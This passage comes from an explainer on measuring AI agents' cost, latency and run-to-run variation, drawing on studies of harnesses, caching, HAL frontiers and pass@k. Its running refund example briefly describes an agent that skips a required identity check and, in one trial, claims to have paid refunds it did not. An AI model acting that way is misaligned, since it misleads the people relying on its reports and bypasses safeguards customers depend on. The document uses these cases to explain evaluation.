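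An agent rereads all the earlier steps at each new step, so a trial's cost grows faster than its length. In the example above, 80 steps would send 7.12 million input tokens, 3.6 times as many as 40 steps. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, recalculated the cost of 600 published coding transcripts and found that the number of steps explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average length of the tool results explained 4%. Some of this is expected, because a trial's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. But a trial with twice as many steps cost about 2.3 times as much, which is more than a proportional increase.

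Kumar and Pandey also simulated a nearly perfect cache, which supplied 98.6% of the input. Ignoring the cache and charging the full price for every input token would overstate the cost about sevenfold. If the cache worked at 75% efficiency, the same mistake would overstate the cost by a factor of 2.4.

### Why a shorter prompt can cost more

A prompt cache compares a new request with an earlier one, starting at the beginning and stopping at the first difference. The provider charges the full price for everything after that point, even if the rest is identical. A harness that put the current time at the top of every request would save almost no money through caching.

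*The Harness Effect* (2026) describes a harness designed to follow this rule. It puts the tool definitions, fixed instructions and history first, and anything that changes between steps, such as the clock or a list of files, at the end. In one test call that began with the same text as an earlier call, 7,876 of 7,886 input tokens came from the cache. This was a favourable case because nearly all of the text was the same.

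The rule also means that a developer can raise the bill by deleting text. *Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price. The harness deletes an old tool result of 1,000 tokens, which is followed by 5,000 tokens of history. This saves the price of 100 uncached tokens at each remaining step. But at the next step, the provider charges the full price for the 5,000 tokens after the deletion instead of a tenth of it, which adds the price of 4,500 uncached tokens. The deletion saves money overall only if the agent takes more than 45 further steps.

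Yang and colleagues then tested a common method that hides all but the latest ten tool results. With no discount for cached tokens, it cut the cost by 19% for one model and 25% for another. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it raised the cost by 116% and 87%, partly because agents took more steps when information was missing.

Adding some relevant code at the start did not save money either. Agents given the code made 18–34% fewer reading and searching commands, but their trials cost 33–42% more with the cache discount applied, and they did not solve measurably more tasks. A count of tokens or tool calls is therefore a poor substitute for the cost itself.

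### Cost per trial and cost per solved task

The refund trials cost $0.45 in total, which gives three different averages:

- cost per trial: $0.45 / 5 = $0.09
- cost per solved task: $0.45 / 4 ≈ $0.11
- cost per success that also kept the rules: $0.45 / 3 = $0.15

Cost per solved task includes the money spent on failures. It equals the cost per trial divided by the pass rate (0.09 / 0.8 ≈ 0.11). The shop should probably use this figure, because the cheapest of the five trials, trial 2, saved money by not verifying the customer.

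An agent can have a low cost per trial because it gives up early. Dividing total cost by the number of successes usually corrects for this, but the result can still make a weak agent look good. For example, a second agent might complete only the easiest 20% of refunds, at $0.01 per trial. Its cost per solved task would be $0.05, less than half that of the first agent, but four in five customers would not get a refund.

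The comparison changes if somebody has to finish the failed refunds. Suppose that an employee does so at a cost of $5 each. An average request then costs:

- first agent: $0.09 + (0.2 × $5) = $1.09
- second agent: $0.01 + (0.8 × $5) = $4.01

The model's charges hardly matter here, and the agent with the better pass rate is much cheaper. This is why a tester should always give the pass rate beside the cost per solved task. (The sum still leaves out the cost of paying the wrong person.)

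A published "cost per task" may differ from the cost per solved task. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, divides the total cost of running its tests by the number of tasks, so its figure is closer to a cost per trial.

### Comparing cost and accuracy together

Early agent leaderboards mostly ranked agents by accuracy alone. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that testers should compare cost and accuracy together. *About HAL*, the introduction to their later Holistic Agent Leaderboard, shows why with the example of an agent that is 1% more accurate than another but costs ten times as much.

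For HAL, Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 trials with 9 models on 9 benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The trials cost about $40,000, or an average of $1.84 each. A shared evaluation harness recorded the tokens used on each task and converted them to dollars using a single price list from 24 September 2025. One run of ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, cost $13 on average, while one run of Online Mind2Web, a browsing benchmark, cost over $450. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the browsing tests because it expected them to cost about $20,000.

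HAL presents its results as a Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if any agent that beats it on one measure does worse on another. On ScienceAgentBench, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27%, while GPT-5 scored 30% and cost about five times as much. Neither keeps the other off the frontier, because o4-mini is cheaper and GPT-5 is more accurate. An agent that scored 26% and cost more than o4-mini would be off the frontier, because neither its accuracy nor its cost would be a reason to choose it over o4-mini.

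Buyers still have to choose a point on the frontier, and calculating the cost of each extra success can help. If a trial costs 1 unit with o4-mini and 5 with GPT-5, then on 100 tasks o4-mini solves 27 for 100 units and GPT-5 solves 30 for 500. GPT-5's three extra successes cost 400 more units, or about 133 each, compared with an average of 3.7 per success for o4-mini. The extra cost might be worth paying for a medical analysis, but probably not for sorting a mailing list. The three-point gap could also be partly due to chance.

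Kapoor and colleagues use a slightly stricter frontier than the basic definition requires. In this example, a company could send a random half of its tasks to o4-mini and the rest to GPT-5, which would give 28.5% accuracy at 3 units per task. An agent that scored 28% for 3 units would therefore be off HAL's frontier, although neither model alone beats it on both measures.

Using a more expensive model often didn't improve results. The most expensive model was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on it in seven. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier.

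HAL also tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it acts. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher level gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract reports lower accuracy in the majority of cases, but the 21 include ties. The result may not hold for current models, because the tested models are old and the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

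Some newer evidence suggests that agents reason more than they need to on easy tasks. Weinberger and Hozez ran Claude Sonnet 5 in DeepSeek's harness, which asked for a lot of reasoning by default. When they added software that adjusted the reasoning effort, the average cost per trial fell from $0.28 to $0.07, and the agent still solved the task in all 15 trials. In their separate tests on harder problems, more effort helped some models on some tasks and only added cost on others.

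Cost still separates models with similar scores. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher on its general index than Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task. Neon beats Carbon on both measures, so Carbon is off the frontier for that index.

Earlier in 2026, The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT-5.5* described a similar case. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 76 on a coding index, but a task cost $2.49 with Grok and $5.07 with GPT. Each model ran in its own company's harness, so these are prices for two complete agents.

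### One model, very different bills

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran the same model in six harnesses on one job, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The model was DeepSeek V4 Flash, and they reached it through a service called Ollama Cloud. The table covers the five harnesses with complete records for all three trials:

| Harness | Share of input from the cache | Average cost per trial |
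|---|---|---|
| PI | 97–98% | $0.08 |
| Codex | 92–96% | $0.15 |
| OpenCode | 64–80% | $0.31 |
| Hermes | 56–89% | $0.60 |
| Claude Code | 2–11% | $1.86 |

Claude Code cost 23 times as much as PI, mostly because very little of its input came from the cache. If the provider had served the same share of input from the cache for Claude Code as for PI, Claude Code's average trial would have cost $0.20. Caching therefore accounts for a factor of about nine, and Claude Code's higher token use accounts for the remaining factor of two and a half.

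Three trials per harness is very few, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap between Claude Code and the others, because its cheapest trial cost $1.21 and the most expensive trial in any other harness cost $1.09. Differences between the harnesses in the middle of the table are much less certain, because the cost of the same job can vary widely within one harness. Hermes's three trials cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09.

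Claude Code's high cost was specific to this combination of harness, service and model. With the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, through the same service, 96–97% of its input came from the cache. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not find out why the cache failed with the older model. They point to an earlier case in which another service had trouble translating Claude Code's requests, but a faulty translation should have affected the newer model too.

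Liu and Han also found that the cost of a harness depends on the model. They compared Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a single tool. With Claude Opus 5.5 on 45 hard coding tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per trial than the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a larger set of easier tasks, the difference was 3%. But with GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode.

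In the GLM-5.3-Flash trials, Claude Code cost more than OpenCode but performed only slightly better. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan with Claude Code and 1.36 yuan with OpenCode. Even if the difference in successes were not due to chance, the five extra successes would have cost about 25 yuan each.

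Liu and Han trace the differences between harnesses to three causes:

- The harness sends its instructions and tool definitions at every step. They take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. Over 100 steps, Claude Code therefore sends 1.58 million more of these tokens than mini-SWE-agent.
- Harnesses keep different amounts of history. Claude Code, for example, also keeps the model's earlier reasoning.
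- The same model can take more steps in one harness than in another.

These causes can work against one another. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the shortest instructions of the three but took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

Weinberger and Hozez report larger gaps. With the same tasks, models and prompts, a success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in PI. Their tasks were small, with fewer than four files each, so Claude Code's long instructions probably made up a larger share of the total cost than in Liu and Han's harder tasks. A company whose agents mostly do short jobs should look especially closely at what the harness sends before the work begins.

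The wording of a task can also affect cost. Weinberger and Hozez asked agents to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one. The six open models they tested wrote 2.4 to 7.4 times as much reasoning as they did with a plain request. The success rate was 95.2%, compared with 96.5% for the plain request, so the extra reasoning brought no visible benefit. But most of the tasks were easy, and few offered a real choice between designs. Still, testers can compare two agents' costs only if both agents get the same prompt.

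### How cost measurements go wrong

**Cached tokens can count twice.** Anthropic's usage records list uncached and cached input separately, while some other software reports a single input figure that already includes cached tokens. Arjmandi's program added the cached tokens in both cases, so it counted them twice when the figure already included them. For a trial with 1,000 input tokens, of which the provider had read 900 from the cache and written 50 to it, the program recorded 1,950 tokens. The share read from the cache therefore appeared to be 46% instead of 90%.

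The effect on cost was much larger than a factor of two, because the program charged the full price for the extra tokens. Suppose that cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price and cache writes cost 1.25 times the full price. The correct cost of this input is then:

50 + (900 × 0.1) + (50 × 1.25) = 202.5

in units of one uncached token. Arjmandi's program subtracted the 900 cache reads from 1,950 and charged the full price for the remaining 1,050:

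1,050 + (900 × 0.1) + (50 × 1.25) = 1,202.5

That is almost six times too much. The mistake affected one harness in the study far more than the others, so it distorted the comparison as well as the totals. Arjmandi originally reported that a general-purpose harness cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's own harness, and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's. He withdrew both figures, and the corrected ratios are 1.3–1.6 and about 1.2.

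A trial that crashes or runs out of time may have used many tokens without reporting them. In Arjmandi's study, 58 attempts with Claude models left no usage record. The provider had charged about $989, but the records accounted for only $701. Per solved task, the general-purpose harness would have cost 0.7 times as much as Anthropic's if all the missing money had gone to Anthropic's harness, and 2.3 times as much if it had all gone to the general-purpose one. We therefore can't tell from the study which harness cost more with Claude. For OpenAI's models, where only six attempts lacked a record, the estimate came within 2% of the charge.

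**Agents in the same test can share a cache.** If two versions of an agent run side by side and begin with the same text, the first is charged full price for that text and the second reads it from the cache. Yang and colleagues found this when they tested adding relevant code to the prompt. The addition seemed to raise the cost by 8%, but the rise was 36% when they counted only the cache reads that each trial could have produced by itself, and 29% when they ran each version alone on a fresh server. The original agent got no such savings from the trials running alongside it, so the shared cache made the addition look much cheaper than it was.

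**Cost totals may omit reasoning tokens.** Some harnesses report these tokens separately from other output, so a tester who adds up only the other output misses them. In one part of Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's work, reasoning made up about a third of the models' total output. They state that their cost table for those trials excludes it.

A cost comparison can go out of date while the agents stay the same, because prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. In HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 used tokens fairly efficiently, but each token was expensive, so it was on the frontier of accuracy and token use in three benchmarks but on the frontier of accuracy and dollar cost in only one.

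The price of cached input matters most for long trials. Liu and Han found that the company behind GLM-5.3-Flash charged 28.7% of the full price for cached tokens, while DeepSeek charged 3.3% for V4-Flash. If the full price stays at $3 per million tokens, input for the 40-step example costs $1.90 at the first rate and $0.48 at the second. A tester who saved the token counts, not just the dollar amounts, can recalculate the cost when prices change without paying to run the trials again.

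### Adjusted cost or billed cost?

Some researchers adjust their costs to remove the effects of an unpredictable cache. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, studied which set of tools made a coding agent cheapest. They found no documented way to turn off caching at Anthropic or OpenAI, so the cost of a trial depended partly on which trials had run just before it. The opening instructions might be billed at full price in the first trial and at a discount in the next.

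Their adjustment charges every trial as though it had started with a similar amount in the cache. For each set of tools, they find the median number of tokens that trials read from the cache at the first step. If a trial read fewer, they charge it as though it had read the median. They don't adjust later steps. They don't publish the amounts the providers charged, because those amounts would depend on the order of the trials.

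In this case, the choice of method changed the main results very little. With Claude on computation tasks, restricting the agent to a single code-running tool saved 24.6% by the adjusted measure and 24.4% with every token charged at full price. With OpenAI's Codex on software repairs, the savings were 19.9% and 17.8%.

Weinberger and Hozez publish a figure they call billed cost. They multiply the tokens each trial used, including any cache reads, by a fixed list of prices. Billed cost therefore reflects cache failures, which an adjustment could hide. In the flight-delay trials, an adjusted figure that assumed a normal cache would have made Claude Code look nine times cheaper, and a company that relied on it would have paid much more than it expected.

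Even a "billed" cost in this sense is calculated from usage records and can differ from the invoice. Arjmandi found the missing $288 only by comparing his records with the account balance. Invoices have limits too, since they may cover several agents at once or a flat-fee subscription. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used flat-rate plans, so they calculated their figure of $1.86 for a Claude Code trial from the service's published prices, and nobody paid that amount.

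The best measure depends on the decision. An adjusted cost is more useful to a developer choosing between two designs, who needs to compare them under equal conditions. A shop setting its budget needs to know what it will pay with its own provider and request pattern, including the cost of any cache failures. Publishing both figures takes little extra work, because a tester can calculate them from the same token counts.

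### What to report

Weinberger and Hozez recommend a long list of measurements for anyone who compares the efficiency of agents. Together with the errors above, it suggests that a cost report should contain at least:

- the uncached input, cache reads, cache writes and output of each trial, with reasoning included in the output
- the price list and its date, with tool and machine charges shown separately
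- the cost per trial and per solved task, beside the pass rate
- the range of costs across repeated trials of the same task
- the number of trials that crashed, ran out of time or left no usage record, with their cost if known
- the model, the reasoning effort, the version of the harness and the service that supplied the model
- whether trials ran side by side or could otherwise share a cache
- the total that the provider charged, and how far it differs from the calculated total.

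If a tester has time for only one of these, it should be the token counts. With them, a reader can recalculate the cost at new prices, work out how well the cache performed, and notice many of the mistakes described here.

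## How is latency measured?

The five refund trials took between 25 and 95 seconds each. A customer watching a chat window may care less about that total than about how soon the first words appear, so testers use several measures of latency:

- Time to first token is the delay between sending the model a request and receiving the first piece of its response.
- Output tokens per second is the speed at which the rest of the response arrives.
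- Time to last token is the delay until the response is complete.
- Time per step covers one model response and the tool calls it makes.
- Wall-clock time covers everything from the start of the task to its end.

The right measure of latency depends on who is waiting. For someone watching a screen, both the time to the first sign of progress and the time to completion matter. A caller hears silence while the agent works, so the delay before each spoken reply matters most. For an overnight job, only the total wall-clock time matters, and only if the job isn't finished by morning.

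Time to first token can be misleading for an agent, because the first tokens are often reasoning or a tool call that the customer never sees. The model's first token might arrive after one second and the first visible word after thirty, so a tester should record both times.

The time for a single response has two parts:

response time = time to first token + (output tokens / tokens per second)

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) models agents this way and adds the time taken by each tool call. Typical values come from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, who collected records of 43 developers' everyday work with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. For Codex, the first token took about 3.1 seconds, the median speed after that was 61.3 tokens per second, and the median response had 184 tokens:

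3.1 + (184 / 61.3) ≈ 6.1 seconds

This figure is rough because it combines typical values from separate distributions. But it suggests that doubling the generation speed would save only about 1.5 seconds per step, since half of each step's time passes before the first token arrives.

### Where the time goes

A task's time consists of model generation, tool execution, waiting for the provider, and retries. Most studies report only the split between the model and its tools, and the results vary widely. *SPORK* (2026), which proposes a way to start tool calls earlier, measured customer service and web research tasks. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured coding tasks and questions that agents answer by searching a local document collection.

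| Source | Work | Share of time spent on tools |
|---|---|---|
| *SPORK* | Customer service (τ²-bench) | 16% |
| *SPORK* | Questions that need web searches (GAIA) | 19% |
| *SPORK* | Hard-to-find facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 37% |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Coding benchmarks | 39% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Everyday coding | 60% |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* | Questions about local documents | 62% |

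The customer-service figure partly reflects an assumption, because the simulated database took at least two seconds to answer each call.

Tools account for 60% of the time in everyday coding because of a few very slow calls. Calls that took over a minute made up about 4% of all calls but 85% of tool time. The median tool time per request was only 0.3 seconds, while the median generation time was 28.8 seconds. A faster model would therefore shorten most requests, but the longest ones depend more on the tools. Tool time also includes some waiting for the user, because the agent's questions count as tool calls and some commands need the user's approval.

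The split also depends on when timing starts. *AgentCgroup* (2026) included the time to start the agent and its container, the isolated environment it works in. On coding tasks that lasted 5 to 11 minutes, start-up took 31–48% of the total, the model took 40–45%, and tools took 13–24%. A company can leave out start-up if it keeps its agents running, but not if it starts a new container for each customer.

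Time spent waiting for the provider usually counts as generation time, and a retry looks like any other call. To measure waiting and retries separately, the harness has to log when it sends each request, when the first and last tokens arrive, when each tool starts and stops, and which calls repeat a failed one.

A trial's total latency can't show what caused a delay. In the refund trials, trial 1 took 40 seconds for six calls, or about 6.7 seconds per call. At that pace, the nine calls in trial 3 would have taken 60 seconds, but the trial took 95. The three failed refund attempts explain some of the extra time compared with trial 1, but something else added about 35 seconds. The agent may have reasoned at length about the error, the payment service may have been slow, or the provider may have been busy.

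### Agents that operate a computer

Agents that use a mouse and keyboard were very slow in 2025. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two of them, S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks from OSWorld. S2 spent 53% of its time planning and 34% reflecting on what it had just done, while GTA1 spent 75% planning and 23% choosing between plans. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took 1–3% of the time. As the history grew, later steps could take three times as long as early ones.

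Both agents also took unnecessary steps. Abhyankar and colleagues wrote down the shortest sequence of human actions they could find for each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, and concluded that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times more steps than necessary. But these figures are not ratios of step counts. They come from dividing the best agent's success rate, 41.4%, by its efficiency scores of 15.6% and 9.6%. Efficiency is:

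average of (human steps / agent steps, or 0 for a failure) × (1 − average steps in failed trials / step limit)

Suppose an agent solves half its tasks in exactly as many steps as a human takes and uses half the step limit on each failure. Its efficiency score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. Dividing its 50% success rate by this score gives 2, even though it wasted no steps on the tasks it solved.

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) times each agent from when it receives its instructions until it finishes or reaches a limit, excluding preparation and grading. Newer agents are much faster. On 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort scored 90.8% and took 89.5 seconds on average, of which 13.8 seconds went to the computer it was operating. The published human time for the original, larger set of tasks is 112 seconds.

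Making one part of the system faster doesn't necessarily make the whole task faster. Standard test software pauses for about two seconds after each action, and Aggarwal and colleagues built a version without that pause. This version cut the computer's processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average task time rose to 99 seconds because screenshots now arrived before a window had finished opening and the agent had to take another.

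Less reasoning can also slow an agent down. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 at medium. At low effort it wrote fewer than half as many tokens, but it repeated unsuccessful actions and needed many more steps.

Browser agents can read a page as text or as a screenshot. Anthropic found that text is faster but uses more tokens than screenshots. Its tests for Claude for Chrome therefore check whether the agent chose the right method for the task, such as text for summarising a Wikipedia article or screenshots for finding a laptop case on Amazon.

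Most of the desktop tasks that Abhyankar and colleagues sampled took longer when they gave S2 a text description of everything on the screen as well as the screenshot. Producing the description alone took 3 to 26 seconds. The extra text did reduce the number of steps from 49 to 17 in GIMP, an image editor, but they tried only one task per application.

### Parallel calls save time without saving tokens

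When two tool calls don't depend on each other, the harness can run them at the same time. Suppose that the shop's agent requests the order and the refund policy in a single response, and that the look-ups take four and five seconds:

| Event | One after the other | At the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes both calls | 0–3 s | 0–3 s |
| Order look-up | 3–7 s | 3–7 s |
| Policy look-up | 7–12 s | 3–8 s |
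| Model reads both results and writes its next call | 12–15 s | 8–11 s |

The customer waits four seconds less, but the model reads and writes the same tokens, so it costs the same. A tester who adds up the tool times would get nine seconds in both cases, although only five seconds passed in the second.

Parallel calls can also improve results at a higher cost but with little added latency. GTA1 requests four plans at once at every step, so it pays for four responses but waits only for the slowest.

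Running tool calls in parallel can save only limited time because most calls depend on an earlier result. According to *SPORK*, only 15–25% of tool calls in GAIA and SWE-bench could run in parallel with the previous call. In the refund task, the agent must not start the payment until the identity check has succeeded.

Batching is a different technique, in which one response contains several actions that run in sequence. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited GPT-6 Astra to one action per response, its score stayed the same, but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds and it wrote about 24% more tokens. Batching saved time and tokens by avoiding extra model responses.

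Agents that are equally fast can differ greatly in cost. Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort and GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort both scored 91.6% and took about 127 seconds per task, but Gemini cost $0.11 and GPT cost $0.71.

### How a time limit turns slowness into failure

Most tests stop an agent after a certain time, and an agent that would have succeeded later then counts as a failure. Salapa (2026), in *kw-bench*, gave agents two hours to find errors in five years of a fictional company's tax records and prepare the corrections. The test ran in containers with four processors and 6 GB of memory. These are the complete results, with one trial per combination:

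| Harness and model | Score | Time | Model calls | Tool calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.542 | 74 min | 83 | 86 | $0.26 |
| micro-cc, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.528 | 120 min (limit) | 186 | 186 | about $2 |
| Codex, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.00 | 121 min (limit) | 167 | 333 | about $3.30 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.00 | 121 min (limit) | 358 | 445 | about $3 |
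| micro-cc, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9986 | 22 min | 74 | 75 | $5.80 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.000 | 24.6 min | 79 | 78 | $5.89 |

The two trials that scored zero went very differently. In Codex, the agent correctly matched the tax returns to the accounts and wrote a working program for part of the data, but it produced none of the required files. It spent 14 minutes on a single response full of repeated text. Salapa estimates that a specialist working alongside it could have had a first draft an hour or two later. In Claude Code, the agent spent the first 94 minutes listing and inspecting files, and it's much less clear that extra time would have helped.

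Time per step was a poor guide to which agent would finish when Claude Code and OpenCode each ran once with DeepSeek. Claude Code averaged 20 seconds per model call, including tool time, and delivered nothing. OpenCode averaged 53 seconds and finished early. One trial each isn't enough to establish which harness is better.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks and no score if they ran out of time. The researchers tried each combination of settings five times. In 42% of the combinations, the agent finished some trials but not others, so a single trial near the limit may pass or fail by luck.

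Leaving out unfinished trials can make an agent look much better. On a task about predicting the shape of RNA molecules, the agents that finished reached 85% of a specialist model's score on average, but only 61.7% of trials finished. Counting the others as zero gives:

0.617 × 0.854 ≈ 0.53

A strict time limit can also favour careless trials. If the shop stopped its agent after 30 seconds, only trial 2, which skipped the identity check, would finish. A tester can measure the effect of a limit by setting a generous one and then calculating how many trials would have succeeded within shorter times.

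### Why latency is hard to reproduce

Latency is the least reproducible of the five dimensions because it depends on conditions that the tester often can't control or even see:

- Provider load: the same request takes longer when many other customers are using the model.
- Rate limits: providers cap how many requests or tokens a customer can send per minute. Above the cap, the harness has to wait and try again.
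- Concurrency: a tester who runs fifty trials at once may reach a rate limit that a single customer would never encounter, or overload the machine that runs the tools.
- Machine size: a program's tests take longer on a computer with fewer processors or too little memory.

In the records that Zhu and colleagues collected, the standard deviation of generation speed across steps was more than half the mean. Longer histories explained part of this variation, and the team suspects that the provider's scheduling and the state of its servers also contributed.

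Averages can still be stable within one setup. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra through the same 50 tasks five times, and the average time per task stayed between 86 and 92 seconds. Times for individual tasks varied more. One spreadsheet task took 97 seconds in one trial but 40 in another because the agent found a quicker way to fill a column. Aggarwal and colleagues warn that their times also reflect the providers' service during the test, and that service can change. A tester can recalculate an old trial's cost from its token counts, but can't work out from them how long the trial would take today.

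A partial remedy is to assume the same generation speed for every model. Aggarwal and colleagues add the time spent on the computer to the number of tokens divided by 100 per second. For GPT-6 Astra at low effort, this gives:

13.8 + (1,579 / 100) ≈ 29.6 seconds

By this measure, GPT-6 Astra is faster than Claude Opus 5 at low effort, although Claude's measured time was about four seconds shorter. The adjusted figure is useful for comparing how efficiently two agents work, but not for estimating how long customers will wait, because it leaves out the time to first token and is only a third of the measured 89.5 seconds.

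### What to report

A single average can't describe a distribution with a few very long waits. In everyday coding, the mean request took 4.3 minutes and the median only 38 seconds, while one request in a hundred took more than 43.9 minutes. A latency report should therefore include:

- the median and a high percentile, such as the 95th, with the number of trials
- the times for all trials together, and for successes and failures separately
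- the time limit and how many trials reached it
- when the clock started and stopped, and how much time went to retries and rate limits
- the model, reasoning effort, harness, provider, and the date and time of the test
- the machine's processors and memory, and how many trials ran at once.

For the refund task, the median latency is 45 seconds and the mean is 51. The slowest trial, trial 3, took 95 seconds and failed. Without it the mean would be 40 seconds, so leaving out failed trials would hide the customer who waited longest and got no refund.

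Five trials are too few to say anything useful about the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of trials finish. If the trials are independent, the chance that all five are faster than the true 95th percentile is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

The slowest of five trials will therefore usually understate it. The shop would need 59 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that slow.

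## Why give an agent the same task several times?

The shop's agent received the same refund request five times and handled it differently almost every time. A tester who saw only trial 1 would have thought the agent was perfect, while one who saw only trial 3 would have thought it claims to have paid refunds when it hasn't. The tester needs repeated trials to see how often each result occurs.

### Why identical trials differ

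A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are picked. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should give the same text.

In practice it often doesn't, because the probabilities themselves can shift slightly. Computers round the result at each stage of a long sum, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100 twice and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally likely,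 a tiny error can change which one has the higher probability.

The order of the additions can depend on what other customers are doing. A provider's server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software may group the sums differently when the batch size changes. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025 that this is the main reason hosted models vary at temperature 0, since the batch size rises and falls with the load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch and still differ between batches, and a customer can't choose which batch a request lands in.

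Hardware can also affect how much a model's answers vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared answers to the same questions on different numbers of graphics chips and found signs that more chips increase the variation. Storing each number with more digits largely removed the variation.

Testers who run a model on their own servers can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives repeatable outputs at an average slowdown of about 34%. It works even above temperature 0 if the tester fixes the random seed. Repeatable outputs help testers reproduce a bug, but they don't replace repeated trials, because a repeatable trial still shows only one of the paths the agent could take. Real customers also won't all word their requests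 the same way.

Some variation between runs comes from outside the agent's model. For example, a web page may change or a command may time out. In τ-bench, the simulated customer words its messages slightly differently each time. Yao and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a good agent should cope with different wordings of the same request.

### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much all this affects a benchmark score. The study tested three open models, each in two harnesses, at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's makers recommend. Each of these 12 combinations ran ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 transcripts.

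The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. For example, Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 in a harness called R2E-Gym solved 19.8% of the tasks in one run and 25.2% in another, although nothing had changed between them. Many papers report a single run, so a published improvement of two or three points may be due to chance.

Temperature 0 didn't make the scores more stable. In two of the six pairings of model and harness, the scores were spread about as widely as at the recommended temperature, and in the other four they were spread more widely. (Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes things worse.)

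Setting the temperature to 0 did change DeepSWE-preview's average score, however. This version of Qwen3-32B, trained for coding, averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but only 19.2% at temperature 0. A tester who chose temperature 0 for stability would have gained no stability and badly underestimated the agent. Devstral-2, the third model, scored about the same at both settings.

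The transcripts usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, a minimal harness the researchers wrote, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0.

For example, one task asked the agent to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The class splits long lists into pages. Qwen3-32B attempted the task twice at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both trials. At token 94, one trial continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

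In the first trial, the agent then assumed where a file was and searched only that file. It was the right file, but the agent inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other trial, the agent searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the difference in wording. That is plausible, because everything a model writes depends on the text before it, but the trials could also have diverged later for other reasons. Finding out how much the wording mattered would require restarting the agent many times from each opening and comparing the success rates.

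### Solved once, or solved every time?

Testers use two main measures to summarise repeated trials. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal pass@1, the expected pass rate for a single trial.

Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where it is easy to test a program and discard it if it fails. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) provided the usual way to estimate it. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each.

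Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 to measure consistency in work such as customer service, where one success in several attempts isn't good enough.

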